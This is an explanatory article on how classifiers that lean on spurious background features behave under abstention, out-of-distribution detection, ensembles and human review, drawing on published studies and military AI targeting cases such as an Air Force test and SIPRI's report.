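### The option to abstain

In *selective classification*, the classifier gives no answer when its confidence, the probability it assigns to its top label, is below a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers. The table shows the same example with a threshold of 70 per cent.

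| Background | Signature | Confidence | Result | Share of training data | Share where background is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 99.4% | Right answer | 85.5% | 45% |
| Right | Wrong | 67.9% | Withheld | 9.5% | 5% |
| Wrong | Right | 67.9% | Withheld | 4.5% | 45% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 99.4% | Wrong answer | 0.5% | 5% |

The classifier answers 86 per cent of cases in the training data. Where the background is unrelated to the label, it answers half of the cases and gets 90 per cent of those right, compared with 50 per cent if it had to answer every case. Abstention therefore prevents most of the errors. But the classifier still reports 99.4 per cent confidence in each answer, and it is wrong about 17 times as often as that confidence implies.

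The gain is much smaller for vehicles on misleading ground. The classifier labels only the one in ten whose signature is also misleading, and it gets all of those wrong. The ground still affects the result, since a tank with a typical signature is labeled "tank" on gravel but gets no label on grass.

Engineers can use the fall in coverage as a warning without knowing any correct labels. Out of 20 vehicles, they would expect about 17 answers on familiar data but only 10 where the background is unrelated. A noisier sensor could also lower coverage, so they cannot identify the cause from the fall alone.

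All of this fails if the classifier never learned the signature, which can happen when an easy feature suppresses a harder one during training. The classifier then relies only on the background and has no conflicting feature to make it withhold an answer. Coverage stays the same as in training, as does confidence, at 95 per cent for every image. But where the background is unrelated to the vehicle, half of the answers are wrong.

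Even a classifier that has learned most of the signature's value may answer too much. If *w* is its weight on the signature, its confidence when the two clues conflict is

1 / (1 + e^(−(2.94 − w)))

The classifier's confidence is below 70 per cent only if *w* is above 2.10, and the ideal weight is 2.20. A classifier with nine-tenths of the ideal weight would be 72 per cent confident, so it would answer every case. Engineers could raise the threshold until coverage fell, but real scores vary for many other reasons, and this variation could hide a small difference between the two kinds of image.

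### Abstention in experiments

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that abstain when their confidence is low, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text with known spurious features. As ordinarily trained models answered fewer cases, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but their accuracy on the worst group did not always rise. On CelebA, where gender is a spurious feature for hair colour, worst-group accuracy fell, because within that group the model was less accurate on the cases where it was more confident. On three datasets, including Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a dataset of sentence pairs, it rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered half of the cases, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

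The explanation again uses the margin *m*, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. If the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least τ, its accuracy is

P(m ≥ τ) / [ P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ) ]

Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, raising the threshold τ increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50 per cent and reduces it if accuracy starts below. For example, suppose two groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84 to 96 per cent. In a group with an average margin of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31 to 18 per cent.

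Training for the worst group with group DRO largely solved the problem in these experiments, because worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell.

Another possible remedy is to measure confidence differently. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied three models that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The usual measure of confidence is the difference between the two highest class scores. With a target of answering 80 per cent of Waterbirds images, this measure left the answer rate for the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using only the highest score reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but the error rate among answered images rose by about 2 points.

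On NICO++, which shows objects in six kinds of surroundings, using the highest score raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points, and for one of the models it did not narrow the coverage gap at all. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that random noise narrows a coverage gap, because it makes abstention more arbitrary. A useful test of a new measure is therefore whether it does better than adding noise to the old one. The highest score passed this test on Waterbirds but failed it for one model on NICO++.

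Swapping the background behind a bird from land to water, or the reverse, changed the usual confidence measure 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type. The background therefore affects whether these models make a prediction, as well as which prediction they make.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on tanks and trucks will also receive inputs from objects that are neither. Engineers can add an *out-of-distribution detector*, which rejects inputs that seem unlike the training data. But the detector may accept a tractor on gravel because the training data also contains gravel.

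Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on landscapes without birds. They set an out-of-distribution detector to accept 95 per cent of the bird pictures. When half of the training birds had the matching background, so that the background gave no information about the label, the detector wrongly accepted 60 per cent of the empty landscapes. When 90 per cent did, it accepted 74 per cent. The networks labelled 94 per cent of the empty water scenes "waterbird".

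The increase from 60 to 74 per cent is only slightly larger than the spread between runs, which was about 12 points. Most of the difficulty was present even without a spurious correlation, probably because a landscape with no bird looks much like one with a small bird.

Detectors that examine the network's internal features did much better on pictures unrelated to birds or landscapes. When 70 per cent of training backgrounds matched, two such detectors accepted less than 1 per cent of these pictures, while a detector based on the network's confidence accepted 48 per cent. But the same two detectors accepted 58 and 69 per cent of the empty landscapes. A detector can therefore do very well on irrelevant pictures and still miss unfamiliar objects in familiar surroundings.

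*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for this with a method called SPROD. SPROD calculates the average internal features of each class and assigns every training image to the nearest average. It then splits each class into the images it assigned correctly and those it assigned to another class, and averages each part separately. After one more round of sorting, it judges a new image by its distance from the nearest average. A tank on grass can then be close to an average for tanks on grass, instead of being judged unfamiliar because most tanks were on gravel.

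SPROD's false-acceptance rate was on average 9.3 per cent lower than the next best method's, and it needs no group labels. But the training data must include exceptions, such as tanks on grass, because without them SPROD has nothing to average. It also assumes that the misclassified images are those with the misleading background. Engineers make the same assumption when they give extra weight to a first model's mistakes, and it can be wrong.

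### Whether ensembles err together

An *ensemble* combines several models. Their agreement, which people often take as a sign that the answer is right, is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same spurious feature. Suppose three models each label 95 per cent of the training images correctly. If their errors were independent, the odds that a unanimous label was correct would be 19³, or 6,859 to 1. If all three classify by the ground in the image, they mislabel the same images and the odds are only 19 to 1. On images where the ground is unrelated to the vehicle, the models still always agree, but the odds that they are right are even.

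Two models are more useful if one uses only the ground and the other only the signature. Withholding the answer whenever they disagree gives the same 50 per cent coverage and 90 per cent accuracy as in the table above. Adding more models helps only if they use different evidence.

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) found in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* that spurious features can make models disagree. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, then tested them on zeros, which belong to none. When colour indicated the class in at least 95 per cent of the training images, the networks tended to give confident but conflicting answers to the zeros. Without colour, complete conflict was rare. Disagreement would therefore have helped to identify the zeros as unfamiliar.

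But the zeros were apparently plain, so the networks lacked the familiar clue to agree on. In another version, a single coloured pixel always indicated the class, and the networks began to agree again as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that every member of an ensemble can learn the same shortcut, leaving no conflict to detect.

Researchers also disagree about whether ensembles help the groups that single models classify worst. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) found that combining networks of the same design helped these groups most, because the networks' predictions differed more for them. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that ensembles can benefit one group more than another and increase unfairness. The results may be compatible, since a majority vote corrects a model's error only when most of the models classify the example correctly.

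Two studies found that language models often make the same errors, though neither traced those errors to spurious features. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance, and 60 per cent of the time on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Weaker models may partly explain the vote's lower accuracy, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

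### The US Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

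That could mean an average confidence of 90 per cent, or high confidence in nine answers out of ten. Either way, a threshold like the example's 70 per cent would probably have let most of the wrong answers through. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar pattern with altered photographs and tissue images from a new hospital system. As the data became less like the training data, abstention became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones.

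Simpson blamed the training data, but neither he nor Defense One identified a spurious feature. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. A missile also looks different from above, so even a program that relied only on the missile's shape could have failed. The test is therefore good evidence that the program failed under distribution shift with misplaced confidence, but it is only a possible case of a spurious feature.

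### What a human reviewer can catch

Engineers often send the withheld cases to a person. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the reviewer decides these cases without seeing the model's prediction. That is sensible in the worked example because, where the background is unrelated to the vehicle, the classifier's preferred label is wrong in 90 per cent of the withheld cases and the signature is right in 90 per cent.

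A human reviewer can also come to rely on the background, as the classifier does. When the clues conflict in the training data, the background is right 68 per cent of the time, so a reviewer with long experience of those sites could reasonably learn to trust it. At the new sites, that reviewer would be wrong in nine out of ten withheld cases. The workload would also grow from 14 per cent of all vehicles to 50 per cent.

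The answers that the classifier does give are harder to review, because the ground and the signature agree in all of them. At the new sites, one in ten of these answers is wrong, and a reviewer who uses the same two clues from the same image will approve the wrong answers along with the right ones. Suppose the reviewer also has a separate source, such as another sensor, that is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the classifier's. If the reviewer approves only the labels that match this source, 82 per cent pass and 98.8 per cent of those are correct. A heat map would not be a separate source, because it comes from the same image.

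*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reaches a similar conclusion about independent sources. It mainly concerns unfair treatment of groups of people, but several of its examples fit the definition of a spurious feature. For instance, a system might treat armed men moving in a group as fighters, even in a region where men also carry weapons to hunt or celebrate. A reviewer who knows the region might recognise a hunting party, but one who shares the developers' assumptions might take the weapons as confirmation.

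SIPRI recommends several layers of verification, including checks against other sources. It warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and of reviews that become "rubber stamping". These findings come from published research, interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so they don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. SIPRI leaves open whether looking for bias would overburden people in a fast-moving operation. Nobody reviews each target when weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, so most of the experts wanted to limit such weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots.

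Reviewers can also catch an error if they know roughly what the results should look like. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators keep this intuition when AI is used narrowly. The intuition would help them question a report of 40 tanks in a village square, but would help much less with a single truck mislabelled as a tank on a gravel lot where a tank could plausibly be.

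These checks take time. Bruun and Bo, writing about the SIPRI report, say that faster targeting leaves users little or no time to find and correct bias. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, one Air Force initiative is meant to let the United States hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, reviewing each target for ten minutes would take about 167 reviewers working at once.

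US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. One strike destroyed a primary school and killed more than 170 people, and critics attributed targeting errors to overreliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a different failure, in which a note identifying the building as a school was missed in a system of ageing databases. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person, which would suit both this kind of failure and spurious features. A map can reveal a school because it doesn't depend on the targeting database, but to identify a vehicle that arrived that morning, the reviewer would need another sensor or a witness.
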